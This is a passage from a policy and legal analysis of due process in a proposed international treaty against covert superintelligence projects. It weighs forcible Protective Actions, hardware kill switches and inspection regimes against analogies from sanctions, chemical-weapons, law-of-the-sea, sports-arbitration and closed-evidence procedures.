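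The draft treaty creates no strike force but permits member states to carry out Protective Actions with their own forces, and they could rely on their own intelligence. The Council can recommend an action, but a state does not have to wait for the recommendation. Under Article XII, a single government could therefore judge the evidence, choose the target and destroy it, whereas even the 1267 regime left each listing to a committee.

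### What the acting state would have to show

The draft treaty defines twenty terms but not "credible evidence". It also makes accusations easier to prove by assuming that a developer who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. The wording offers no way to rebut this assumption. A hospital group that trained a diagnostic model above 10²⁴ FLOP without permission would count as pursuing superintelligence, even though the technical body could have authorised the same run in advance as medical technology.

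There is reason for caution, since nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and a hidden project is unlikely to disclose its purpose. But under the clause, the accuser does not have to prove the most serious part of the charge, whereas the 2013 Kadi judgment placed the burden of proof on the authority.

The acting state would still need evidence that an unauthorised run was under way, which can be hard to get from outside. In an earlier paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart (2024) thought it difficult to tell what chips are doing from outward signs such as power consumption. They worried that violators would escape notice, but the same uncertainty could lead a state to attack a site where no such run was under way. An inspection would often settle the question, but Article XII neither requires one before an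 attack nor includes one among the steps to try first.

### How the draft measures up

The sanctions cases produced seven elements of due process. The draft gives some of them to its member states and almost none to anyone else.

| Element | Accused member state | Company, researcher or outside state |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Of a complaint under Article XI, but not necessarily of an attack | A public statement, at the time of the attack or later |
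| Reasons | The complaint and the public statement | The public statement only |
| Access | Can complain to the Council | None |
| Hearing | Five days to provide clarification, unless another state acts first | Only if a member government speaks for them |
| Independent review | None | None |
| Binding remedy | Measures against a state that acted wrongly, if the Council agrees | None in their own right |
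| Periodic review | None for individual measures | None for individual measures |

The public statement can come after the event, as the reasons for a first listing can under the 2008 Kadi judgment. But it does not have to disclose the evidence, which an innocent operator would need to rebut. The draft provides for a conference of member states every three years, but the conference would examine how the treaty as a whole was working.

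### Could a state block a finding against itself?

A state on the Executive Council could block a finding against itself. Article III of the treaty requires consensus for "all proactive Executive Council decisions", and no member has to stand aside when the Council considers its conduct. Suppose that China, as a Council member, disabled a data centre in a third country by mistake. If that country had joined the treaty, it could complain under Article XI, which expressly covers the misuse of Protective Actions, but a finding against China would need China's consent.

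The draft does not define "proactive", so a lawyer might argue that reviewing a past attack is reactive and therefore not subject to the consensus rule. This would make little difference, because a majority on a two-member Council is also both members. Excluding the accused member would leave its chief rival as sole judge. Enlarging the Council would help only if the voting rule also changed, since each new member would otherwise have the same power to block.

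A state outside the Executive Council could not vote on its own case, but one friendly Council member would be enough to protect it. The 1267 regime had a similar weakness until the Security Council adopted reverse consensus. The same kind of rule could let an independent investigator's finding stand unless every Executive Council member rejected it.

The draft has no such investigator. The technical body comes closest, but its head and budget depend on the Council, and it must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. The Council is not a neutral reviewer even when its members agree, because it may have recommended the attack it later examines.

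The consensus rule also only partly protects the two founding powers. The United States could block a Council finding that an American developer had broken the limits, but it could not stop China from reaching the same conclusion alone and taking a Protective Action against the site.

### Companies, researchers and states outside the treaty

Only member states can raise a concern under Article XI. If a foreign government destroyed a company's data centre, the company would have to persuade its own government to complain, as people on the 1267 list had to before 2006. That government might refuse, especially if it had secretly backed the project or helped with the attack.

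National law would provide some of the missing safeguards. Each member state must have an agency that polices restricted research and imposes penalties, and a company or researcher could challenge the agency's decisions where domestic courts allow it. Those courts would offer much less protection against a foreign air strike.

Researchers can also ask the technical body to clarify or change the boundaries of restricted research. When American or Chinese officials interview a researcher, the researcher's home government may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. The draft gives informants far more protection, requiring member states to protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation and offer them asylum. The articles on information-gathering and disputes give no corresponding right to someone wrongly accused by an honest informant.

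States outside the treaty would be the least protected. Members would deny them AI chips and could take Protective Actions against them, but these states could not use the complaints procedure. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked afterwards. Members promise not to retaliate against a proper Protective Action or treat it as aggression, but a state that never signed would not be bound by that promise. It could still complain to the UN Security Council or claim a right to defend itself.

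None of the articles on inspections, disputes and Protective Actions mentions compensation. If a state attacked the wrong site, the Council could take the same measures against it as against an illegal AI project, but these would restrain the state without repairing the damage. The list of measures is open-ended, so the Council could perhaps order payment if its members agreed.

The only safeguard for bystanders is an instruction to the attacker to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That harm could be extensive. According to Stauffacher, attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict.

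### Why the authors wanted speed and openness

Scher and colleagues defend the short deadlines as a way to avoid needless force. They hope the procedure is fast enough for governments to wait for a ruling before they act, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. A government that feared human extinction would not wait as long as petitioners to the UN Ombudsperson do. Scher and colleagues borrowed the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for a reply, and cut that to five.

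The draft's 10²⁴ limit is deliberately cautious, and developers had already passed it by 2025 without catastrophe. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s, working at half its rated speed, would reach it in less than two and a half days, so even five days might seem too long. But a run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster nearly eight months, leaving time for a complaint, an inspection and a reply unless another state discovered the run near its end.

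The deadlines also apply only to the accused state. The Council has no time limit for its ruling, so a government that has waited five days for an answer might conclude that no ruling is coming and attack anyway.

Arms control treaties often leave the threat of force unstated. The authors spelled it out because they consider deterrence central to the treaty and think it works better when everyone knows the consequences. Writing it into the treaty also let them attach conditions to the use of force. They point out that states have acted against suspected weapons programmes before. Their examples include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges and was reportedly built by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' air strikes on Iran in June 2025.

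This is a reasonable argument for stating limits on a power that governments will claim anyway. Under the same article, however, other members are not to regard "measured" actions as provocative. The acting state can call its own attack measured until the Council rules, and a Council member can block a ruling.

The paper acknowledges that its plan creates some opportunities for authoritarian government, though it argues that an unchecked race to superintelligence would create more. Where the treaty expands a government's domestic powers, the paper suggests multilateral controls, narrowly defined authority and transparency, but it does not mention an independent reviewer.

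### Chips that need a government's permission

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) identifies two models of enforcement in the literature. In one, violations lead to sanctions or referral to the UN Security Council, as under other treaties. In the other, states hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) develops the second model in detail. Each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that can check what the chip is doing and enforce rules on it. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), notes that the power to set those rules could lie with anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. One possible rule is that a chip works only with an electronically signed operating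 licence.

The user's protection depends on how many governments must sign. In one version, each bloc of states can disable much of the others' AI hardware. The 2025 proposal presents this as leverage that lagging countries could use to press the leaders to slow down or share technology. A bloc could therefore switch off chips without alleging any violation.

In another version, a licence from any one of several major states is enough, so chips stop only if all of those states refuse. The proposal suggests this as a guard against abuse of power. It would protect an innocent developer well, because a single government that doubted the accusation could keep the chips running, but it would also protect a guilty developer backed by one of those states. Under either version, governments could decide for political reasons, with no independent judge of the facts.

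Some of the other safeguards would be built into the chip. It could always allow computation on small clusters, and authorities could irrevocably approve certain workloads, such as running a model they had confirmed to be safe. A hospital that relied on such a model could keep using it during a dispute. Refusing a licence also need not damage the hardware. If the governments had made a mistake, they could switch the chips back on, although the operator would still have lost the work in between.

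These controls affect only chips that contain the mechanism, so states would need some other way to stop a covert project that used ordinary chips. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches and shared hardware licences as ways to discourage countries from leaving their treaty, but they left both out to keep its methods of deterrence to a minimum.

### Proposals with less enforcement, or less law

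Some proposals include no reviewer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, and the fear of sabotage would deter states from trying. Each government would judge the danger for itself, so a target would have nobody to appeal to. The proposal for licensed chips calls its own system of vetoes a "less explosive" variant of this idea.

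Other proposals leave out coercion. Scher and Thiergart cover only the detection of violations and explicitly set enforcement aside. Stauffacher wants binding rules only for the most extreme risks, and would apply them to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. He would have UN bodies negotiate the rules and review the threshold, but does not give them the power to disable anything.

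*International Agreements on AI Safety* by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) proposes a milder power. Under its treaty, an international network of AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models above a computing threshold and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause does far less damage than an air strike, but a developer might still have good grounds to contest one. The paper reports that the science of testing AI models is immature. Changing a test's wording can significantly alter the result, and the British institute has said that such tests cannot certify a system as safe.

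Researchers disagree about who should have to prove whether a model is safe or dangerous. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Under their rule, a right of appeal might be worth little, since a developer could lose simply because no test could prove its model safe.

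No treaty text published in 2026 appears to offer the targets of AI enforcement a tribunal or an appeal. An earlier proposal, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024), comes closer by listing "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes" among the institutions that a treaty could create. Treaty disputes usually arise between states, so the mechanism would help a company only if the rules let it bring a case.

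*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. A reader commenting on an online summary of the plan worried that AI developers and the owners of their computers would hesitate to use a kill switch because using it would cost them money. The reader proposed giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly.

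## Should review come before or after a project is disabled?

The European courts let the authorities freeze Kadi's money first and justify the freeze afterwards. This sequence works for a freeze because a judge who rules late can still release the account. It works much less well for an attack on a data centre, because a judge may not be able to undo the damage.

### What a later ruling can undo

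If an enforcement body bombs a data centre, compensation can pay for new chips and buildings, but the operator may need years to rebuild, and its customers will have gone elsewhere.

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, so deleting it does little lasting harm if someone keeps a copy under seal that the operator can load later. If no copy survives, the operator has to repeat the training and may not get quite the same model, even with the same data and code. Stopping a training run usually does less harm, because developers save their progress at intervals and can resume from the last saved point.

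An enforcement body may therefore be able to stop a project either by switching off its chips and sealing its files, or by destroying the chips and wiping the files. Both would halt the work that day, but a judge could order the chips and files returned only if they had not been destroyed.

The harm from a real project may be irreversible too. Once its developers have finished a dangerous model and sent copies elsewhere, no ruling can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues think AI systems doing AI research might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Always waiting for a hearing and always striking first can each lead to an irreversible mistake.

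### The test in Mathews v. Eldridge

American lawyers usually approach the timing of a hearing through the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his case on paper, and he claimed a right to a hearing first. The Court ruled against him. It said that the procedure a person is owed depends on three factors:

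- the private interest that the official action affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and how much additional safeguards would probably reduce the risk
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the additional safeguards

The result depended partly on whether the loss could be repaid later. The encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)* explains that a person who won at the later hearing received full back payment. The Court also thought that doctors' reports left less room for error than evidence that depended on a witness's honesty. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing to live on while they waited.

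Justice William Brennan, dissenting in Eldridge's case, pointed out that the family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. Back payment would not have made up for that. A measure that can be reversed later can still do permanent harm while it lasts, so a reviewer has to ask what the person will go through in the meantime.

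Four Supreme Court justices also applied the test in a security case, *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), which concerned an American citizen whom the military held as an enemy combatant. They accepted that soldiers need not hold a hearing before capturing someone on a battlefield. But they concluded that once the government decided to keep holding him, it owed him notice of the factual basis for his classification and a fair chance to rebut it before a neutral decision-maker.

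The test is part of American constitutional law and would not bind an international body. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that it treats procedure as a means to accurate results and overlooks the dignity of the person affected. The test also doesn't specify how to weight its factors. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* treats the test as a calculation whose inputs the user can vary. The same approach can show which facts matter most for a covert AI project.

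### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an enforcement body is watching 200 suspicious sites, four of which are covert AI projects. Its detection methods catch 90% of real projects but also wrongly flag 5% of innocent sites. On average, they flag 3.6 of the four real projects and 9.8 of the 196 innocent sites, about 13 in all. About 27% of the flagged sites are real projects. The share is this low because there are 49 innocent sites for every real project, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than true ones.

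Now suppose a separate team checks each flagged site using different evidence, and confirms 90% of the real projects and 10% of the innocent sites. That leaves 3.24 real projects and 0.98 innocent sites, so 77% of the confirmed sites are real projects. The second check reduces the number of innocent sites the body would destroy from almost ten to about one.

Under the *Mathews* test, the second check is a highly valuable additional safeguard. The test's third factor is the burden this check places on the public.

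### What the wait costs

Suppose the check takes three days and a real project has a 0.1% chance each day of succeeding, meaning it produces the dangerous model before anyone stops it. Its chance of succeeding during the check is then 0.3%. Across the 3.6 real projects, the delay leads to 0.011 successes on average, or about one in every ninety rounds of enforcement like this one.

The check's own mistakes do far more harm than the delay. It wrongly clears 10% of the real projects it examines, or 0.36 of a project on average. If a cleared project carries on for a year, it has a 31% chance of success, about a hundred times the risk from the three-day wait. Because the check clears only one real project in ten, its mistakes lead to about ten times as many successes overall as the delay does, or 0.11 on average. On these figures, three more days of review would be worthwhile if they lowered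 the share of real projects wrongly cleared by one percentage point.

Together, the two risks of prior review add about 0.12 expected successes, while the review spares nearly nine innocent sites, or roughly seventy sites for each added success. Someone who believes that a single success could kill everyone would destroy all 13 sites at once. This is a serious argument against prior review, and faster review would not overcome it, because most of the risk comes from letting real projects go.

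### How a pause changes the balance

The enforcement body might instead pause all 13 sites on the first day and review them while they are idle. If the pause works, waiting adds no danger, so the reviewers can take the time to be thorough. Suppose a thirty-day review wrongly clears only 1% of real projects but still wrongly identifies 10% of innocent sites as real projects.

| Response to the flagged sites | Innocent sites destroyed | Successes within a year, on average |
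|---|---|---|
| Destroy all of them at once | 9.8 | 0 |
| Three-day review, no pause | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Thirty-day review, no pause | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Pause and three-day review | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Pause and thirty-day review | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The longer review cuts the risk by about nine-tenths if projects are paused while it runs. Without a pause, it gains almost nothing because the real projects keep working for the whole month. A pause during a short review also helps very little, so the benefit depends on using the extra time well. The enforcement body could reduce the remaining risk by monitoring the sites it had cleared.

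Almost ten innocent operators each lose a month of work, nearly 300 days in total, and a small company might go bankrupt. A short hearing in the first few days could correct the most obvious mistakes.

### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the two checks make independent errors. Suppose the detection methods flagged a site because it used a lot of electricity, but it was mining cryptocurrency. A second team looking at the same electricity records would probably make the same mistake. If the second team confirmed 60% of the innocent sites that had misled the first, only 36% of the confirmed sites would be real, instead of 77%.

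A second check therefore has to draw on a different source. Scher and colleagues list several ways to find hidden chips, including supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. These could support independent checks, but findings from three intelligence agencies count as one source if all three rely on the same informant.

The example also assumes that the body knows how many of the suspected sites have real projects. If just one of the 200 did, 8% of the flagged sites would be real, rising to 45% after the second check. In practice nobody would know the number, and an enforcement body that had never found a covert project could not measure how well its methods worked.

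A project in the last days of a training run is more dangerous than one still installing its chips, but the example uses the same chance of success for every day. If that daily chance were above about 3.5%, the three-day wait would do more harm than the wrongly cleared projects. The figures also leave out the possibility that an attack starts a war, and they hold only if a pause stops a project completely and destroying a site ends it.

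### Twelve hours to stop an inspection

Some international bodies decide urgent questions within hours or weeks. The Chemical Weapons Convention has one of the shortest deadlines. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets any member state request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The request goes to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose 41-state Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention.

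An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council's whole membership, or 31 members, vote to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. The OPCW's *Executive Council* notes that most decisions of substance need only two-thirds, and that members have generally sought consensus. The drafters could let inspections go ahead by default because an unjustified inspection does limited harm. The draft AI treaty, by contrast, requires approval for an inspection but not for an attack.

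An annex reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the timetable for these inspections. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Within 12 hours of their arrival, it must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. It must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108. In the meantime, the state and the inspectors can negotiate where the boundary runs and what the inspectors may see. No inspector can be a national of the accused state or the state that requested the inspection.

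The procedure preserves evidence without stopping work. Inspectors can photograph traffic at the exits and, within limits, search departing vehicles, but they may not search people or private cars. They also must not unreasonably hamper the site's normal operation. These rules suit bulky chemical equipment, but a developer could send an AI model out over the internet or carry it out on a disk, so a pause on an AI project would also have to cover network connections and storage devices.

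The convention also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off computers unrelated to chemical weapons. At an AI site, inspectors need to see the computers, so an AI regime would have to protect trade secrets another way, perhaps by limiting what inspectors could copy or take away.

Independent scrutiny continues after the inspection. The Council reviews the inspectors' report and considers whether the accused broke the convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, the Council can consider making it pay part of the cost.

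No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), so nobody knows how well the procedure works under pressure. The staff train for one every year, but 51 of the 193 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Governments have preferred improvised missions, including those in Syria.

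The law-journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have asked for an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching air strikes a week after a chemical attack at Douma.

States have made some use of the convention's milder procedure, a request for clarification with a ten-day deadline. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia one through the Council on 5 March 2026, and Russia replied on 13 March. France wrote to the Council again on 4 May, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). The deadline produced a prompt answer, but an answer is easier to get than access to a site.

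### A month to free a ship

The law of the sea has a procedure for property that a government has seized but not destroyed. A coastal state that suspects a foreign ship of illegal fishing, for example, may detain it for months before a trial. If the two governments have not agreed on another court within ten days of the detention, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows the ship's flag state to ask the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) to order its release.

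Under the timetable in ITLOS's *Prompt Release of Vessels and Crews*, a case takes about a month. The tribunal must fix a hearing within 15 days, the detaining state can reply in writing up to 96 hours before the hearing, and each side normally gets one day to argue. The tribunal then gives its judgment within 14 days of the hearing. If the flag state wins, the judges set a bond, and the ship goes free once the owner has posted it. The domestic courts, not the tribunal, decide whether the crew broke the law.

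The flag state can authorise someone else, such as the shipowner's lawyer, to apply on its behalf. An AI treaty could use the same rule to let a company apply to a tribunal, although the company would still need its government's permission.

The tribunal has kept to its timetable. In its first case, over the tanker *Saiga*, ITLOS issued an order on 13 November 1997 and gave judgment on 4 December, but Guinea held the ship until the end of February. Governments can also be slow to apply. Australia seized the Russian-flagged *Volga* in February 2002, and Russia did not apply until December. States have brought ten of these cases, only one of them since 2007. That one, over the tanker *Heroic Idun*, is No. 30 in ITLOS's *Contentious Cases*, which now runs to No. 33.

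In 2007 Japan asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to order Russia to release a fishing vessel, the *Tomimaru*, but Russia had already confiscated it and the Russian courts had upheld the confiscation. The tribunal held that it had nothing left to decide. A body enforcing an AI agreement could defeat a right to prompt review in the same way if it were allowed to destroy a site before the hearing.

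In the *Volga* case, Australia wanted the ship to carry a tracking device as a condition of release. The tribunal refused because the convention provides only for a bond or other financial security. An AI tribunal would need the power to require continued monitoring as a condition of release. Monitoring would be more useful than a bond, since no sum of money could make up for releasing a dangerous project.

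### Twenty-four hours at the Olympics

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) works even faster. It sends a temporary division to each Olympic Games, with on-site arbitrators whose names are published. A panel must decide within 24 hours of receiving an application, although the division's president can extend the limit in exceptional cases. The panel can establish the facts for itself, announce the result before giving reasons, and keep the reasons brief.

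In extremely urgent cases, the president or the panel can suspend a decision before hearing the other side. They consider whether the applicant needs this to avoid irreparable harm, how likely the applicant is to win, and whose interests weigh more. If a case is too complicated to finish during the Games, the panel can send it to the court's ordinary procedure and leave temporary measures in place. A tribunal for AI enforcement could likewise keep temporary measures in place while a case moves from quick review to full review.

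At the 2026 Winter Olympics, the division handled nine applications and rejected all of them, according to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Milano Cortina 2026 Winter Olympics*. In four, the panel found that it had no jurisdiction. The Russian skier Aleksandr Bolshunov applied on 28 January and received a decision the next day, while the Italian biathlete Rebecca Passler applied on 6 February and had her hearing on the 10th. On 12 February, the Ukrainian skeleton racer Vladyslav Heraskevych challenged his exclusion over a helmet showing athletes killed in the war. The court heard and dismissed his case the following day, according to Penfold and Nestler (2026), in *Vladislav Heraskevych's Olympic helmet appeal dismissed*.

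The challengers may have lost all nine cases because the sports bodies were right each time, or because arbitrators in a hurry tend to defer to the body whose decision they review. Nine cases are too few to tell which. The risk of such deference would be greater in a tribunal whose members feared that they might allow a project capable of ending humanity to go ahead.

The case of Raimo Reinsalu, a figure-skating coach, is the closest parallel to that of a suspected AI project. The International Skating Union suspended him during the Games because a former pupil had accused him of abuse, which he denied. The panel asked whether there was enough initial evidence to justify a temporary suspension, and whether the suspension had a legitimate aim and was proportionate. It did not decide whether the accusation was true. It upheld the suspension, partly because his skater could have another accredited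 coach. A similar test could govern a pause on a data centre, taking into account third parties who depend on it, as the panel did with the skater.

### A judge on the telephone

Domestic courts can act within hours because a judge is always on call. Police who need to search a building urgently can often apply for a warrant by telephone. The Australian Government (1994) provided for telephone warrants in its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, alongside its rules on challenge inspections. This helps to reconcile domestic warrant requirements with international inspections, because the convention lets a host state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it grants inspectors access.

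Some laws let officials act before they go to a judge. Under the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the attorney general can authorise emergency surveillance but must apply to a special court within seven days. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally cannot use what it collected as evidence.

A warrant judge hears only the official's side. That is tolerable for a search or a short pause, which the target can contest afterwards, but it is a weak basis for destroying something.

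### From pause to judgment

These procedures could be combined into one sequence for AI enforcement, with stronger proof required at each stage as the possible harm increases.

The enforcement body would first ask a duty judge to approve a pause, without telling the operator. If it could not wait a few hours, it could act first and seek approval within a day. A pause would mean switching off the suspect chips, cutting their network connections and sealing a copy of the files. The judge would need only reasonable suspicion, and could exempt work that inspectors had already approved.

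A panel of three would then hear the operator within about three days. Like the panel in Reinsalu's case, it would ask whether there was enough initial evidence and whether the temporary shutdown was proportionate. It could lift the shutdown immediately if the operator had a convincing explanation, or replace it with monitoring.

The full review would follow within about a month, as it does for ships. By then inspectors could have examined the chips and records, so the panel would have evidence from inside the site as well as the intelligence that led to the pause. The enforcement body would have to prove its case, and its staff and the duty judge would have no part in the decision. Nothing could be destroyed until the operator had lost at this stage and a short period for appeal had passed. Even then, the panel should ask whether moving the chips to a monitored facility would be enough.

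The sequence also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If a pause continued until someone ended it, an enforcement body could shut down a competitor's data centre indefinitely by delaying the hearing. A pause should therefore lapse unless the panel renews it. But governments could then let a project that broke the rules resume by leaving seats on the panel empty, much as vacancies have weakened the UN's delisting procedures. To prevent this, judges should stay in office until their successors arrive, and reserve judges should fill in for absent ones.

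### When nobody can pause the project

One objection is that this sequence works only where the enforcement body can shut a project down. A company in a cooperative country will obey an order, and chips with built-in licensing might stop working when their licence expires. A covert project in a hostile state may have ordinary chips, its own power supply and armed guards, and an attack may be the only way to stop it. Asking for an inspection would only warn its developers to move the model.

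Some remote measures fall between a pause and destruction. An attacker might disable a site's power or cooling equipment but leave the chips intact, or use a cyberattack to interrupt a run without erasing it. But these methods can fail against a well-protected site, and cutting off electricity can endanger people nearby. In the 1999 war over Kosovo, NATO short-circuited much of Serbia's power grid with graphite filaments. The outages were temporary, but they extended far beyond military users.

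The better reply is that a judge may still be able to review the case first, even if the project can't be paused. The enforcement body can present its evidence to an independent panel in secret, as police do when they apply for a warrant. In the invented example, a three-day review would give each real project an extra 0.3% chance of success, and a six-hour review would give it about 0.025%. Part of the review could happen while forces prepared the attack.

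The larger danger in the example is that the panel wrongly refuses permission. The body could then keep watching the site and apply again with better evidence. If this corrected a wrong refusal within a month, the harm from such mistakes would fall to about that of the three-day wait.

The secret hearing would still be worse than the full sequence. The panel could not ask the operator what the electricity was for, and even with a good second check, nearly a quarter of the attacks would be aimed at innocent sites. The panel should therefore require stronger evidence than it would for a pause, from at least two independent sources.

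Even six hours might be too long in a few cases, such as when a run is about to finish or a model is about to leave the site. If an enforcement body could attack before review in those cases, it would be tempted to call every case urgent. The rules could at least require it to deposit its evidence and its reasons for urgency with the panel before the attack, under seal and with the time recorded. This would take minutes, and it would stop the body from justifying the attack with what it found afterward.

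## How can secret evidence be tested fairly?

A panel deciding whether to let an enforcement body attack a data centre would often have to rely on intelligence. Suppose the main evidence is a photograph of server racks that only six employees could have taken. If the panel shows the operator the photograph, the operator can work out who the informant is, but if the panel withholds it, the operator cannot explain that the racks were scrapped two years ago. Courts have dealt with the same problem since the 1990s, mostly in terrorism and immigration cases. Their methods reduce the unfairness, but most work badly unless the accused learns something specific about the accusation.

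### Telling the accused the essentials

A gist is a summary of the allegations that omits the sources and sensitive detail. The leading case on how much a gist must contain arose from a 2001 British law that let the government detain foreign nationals it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they risked torture at home. Some spent more than three years in high-security conditions without trial. They could appeal to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC), a court that saw all the evidence, but they and their own lawyers saw only the open part.

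In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined what the government had told each of nine detainees. Five had received detailed allegations, such as purchases of particular telecommunications equipment and meetings with named suspects on stated dates. The court held that these men could answer the case against them. Two others were accused of raising money for terrorist groups. The government had disclosed evidence about the money but withheld the evidence linking it to terrorism, which was the part they needed to rebut. The last two had been told little beyond the allegation that they belonged to certain extremist groups. The court held that the procedure was unfair to these last two and to the two accused of fundraising.

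The judges illustrated the difference with an allegation that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi without knowing who had reported him. But if the open case consists only of general assertions, and the court relies "solely or to a decisive degree" on closed evidence, he has no real chance to answer. Similarly, an AI developer could answer a claim that a particular building had housed a forbidden training run from March to June by producing its work schedule for those months, but it could not rebut a claim that it had "links to a covert programme".

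According to the legal database Lexploria, Britain's law lords applied the ruling later in 2009 to control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects who had not stood trial. The EU's judges then set a similar minimum in a case about a French citizen known as ZZ, whom Britain had refused to admit on security grounds. SIAC had written an open judgment and a closed one. Agence Europe's *Court explains reasons for refusing entry into member state* reports that ZZ received only the open judgment, and that the closed one gave the full reasons, which concerned terrorist activities of the Armed Islamic Group.

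*ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, distinguishes the grounds for a decision from the evidence behind them. A government may withhold evidence only as far as strictly necessary, and the person must always be told the essence of the grounds. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal held that the need for confidentiality could affect how the government disclosed that essence but could not excuse withholding it, as WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) records.

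Sometimes the essence of an allegation is the secret. If only one engineer knew when a training run had started, giving the operator the date would identify the engineer. Under the *ZZ* rule, the government must then disclose the date or drop the allegation. A government can bear that choice when losing means that one man enters the country, but would be unlikely to accept it if it believed a project could kill everyone. Another weakness of a gist is that the accuser usually drafts it, and the accused cannot compare it with the file.

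### A lawyer who cannot consult the client

A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who can make that comparison. Canada used a version of this system in deportation cases, and the European Court of Human Rights cited it with approval in *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996). In the British system, the advocate reads the closed file and attends the secret hearings on behalf of the accused. The advocate can question the government's witnesses about whether the secrecy is necessary, press for more disclosure and argue that the evidence is weak. But once the advocate has opened the closed file, they need SIAC's permission to communicate with the accused or the accused's ordinary lawyers.

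Nine of the thirteen advocates then serving told a parliamentary committee that this ban caused them serious difficulties. An advocate can show that two intelligence reports contradict each other, but cannot ask the client why he was in a certain town. The European Court of Human Rights concluded in 2009 that an advocate could do nothing useful unless the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give instructions, so special advocates are a poor substitute for the gist, although they can supplement it.

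An advocate for an AI developer would also need engineers with security clearance, since a lawyer might not notice that a pattern of electricity use fitted weather forecasting as well as AI training. The panel could relax the ban on contact by letting the advocate send the developer written questions, once a judge had checked that they would not expose a source. The judge would block some questions, because even one that looks harmless can reveal secret information.

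Special advocates deal with evidence that the government wants to use. The government may also have material that it does not intend to use but that could help the accused. In British criminal cases, the Strasbourg judges allowed a trial judge to inspect such material alone and decide whether to disclose it. But they found this unfair in *Edwards and Lewis v United Kingdom* (2004), where the same judge also had to decide a factual question to which the secret material might have been relevant. An AI tribunal could avoid this by having one judge rule on disclosure and others decide the case.

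### Closed evidence before the EU's judges

The EU's General Court had no procedure for closed evidence until 2015. *EU Closed Evidence by Stealth* (Abazi and Eckes, 2018) traces the change to the terrorist sanctions cases. Governments did not trust the court with their secrets, and the judges kept annulling listings because they had not seen the evidence. The new procedure is in Article 105 of the court's rules (General Court, 2024).

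A party that wants to rely on secret material, such as the EU Council in a sanctions case, files it separately and explains why disclosure would harm security or international relations. The judges examine it without showing it to the other side, then proceed much as the 2013 Kadi judgment required. If the party cannot justify the secrecy, it must release the material or do without it. If it can, it may still have to supply a summary. Article 105 also gives the party two weeks to withdraw the material after the judges accept that it is confidential, and they then disregard it in their judgment.

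Under Article 105(8), the judges may base their judgment on evidence that the other side has never seen if the party that submitted it has not withdrawn it and they consider it essential to the case. They must limit this to what is strictly necessary and, as under the Kadi rules, take into account that the other side could not comment on the evidence.

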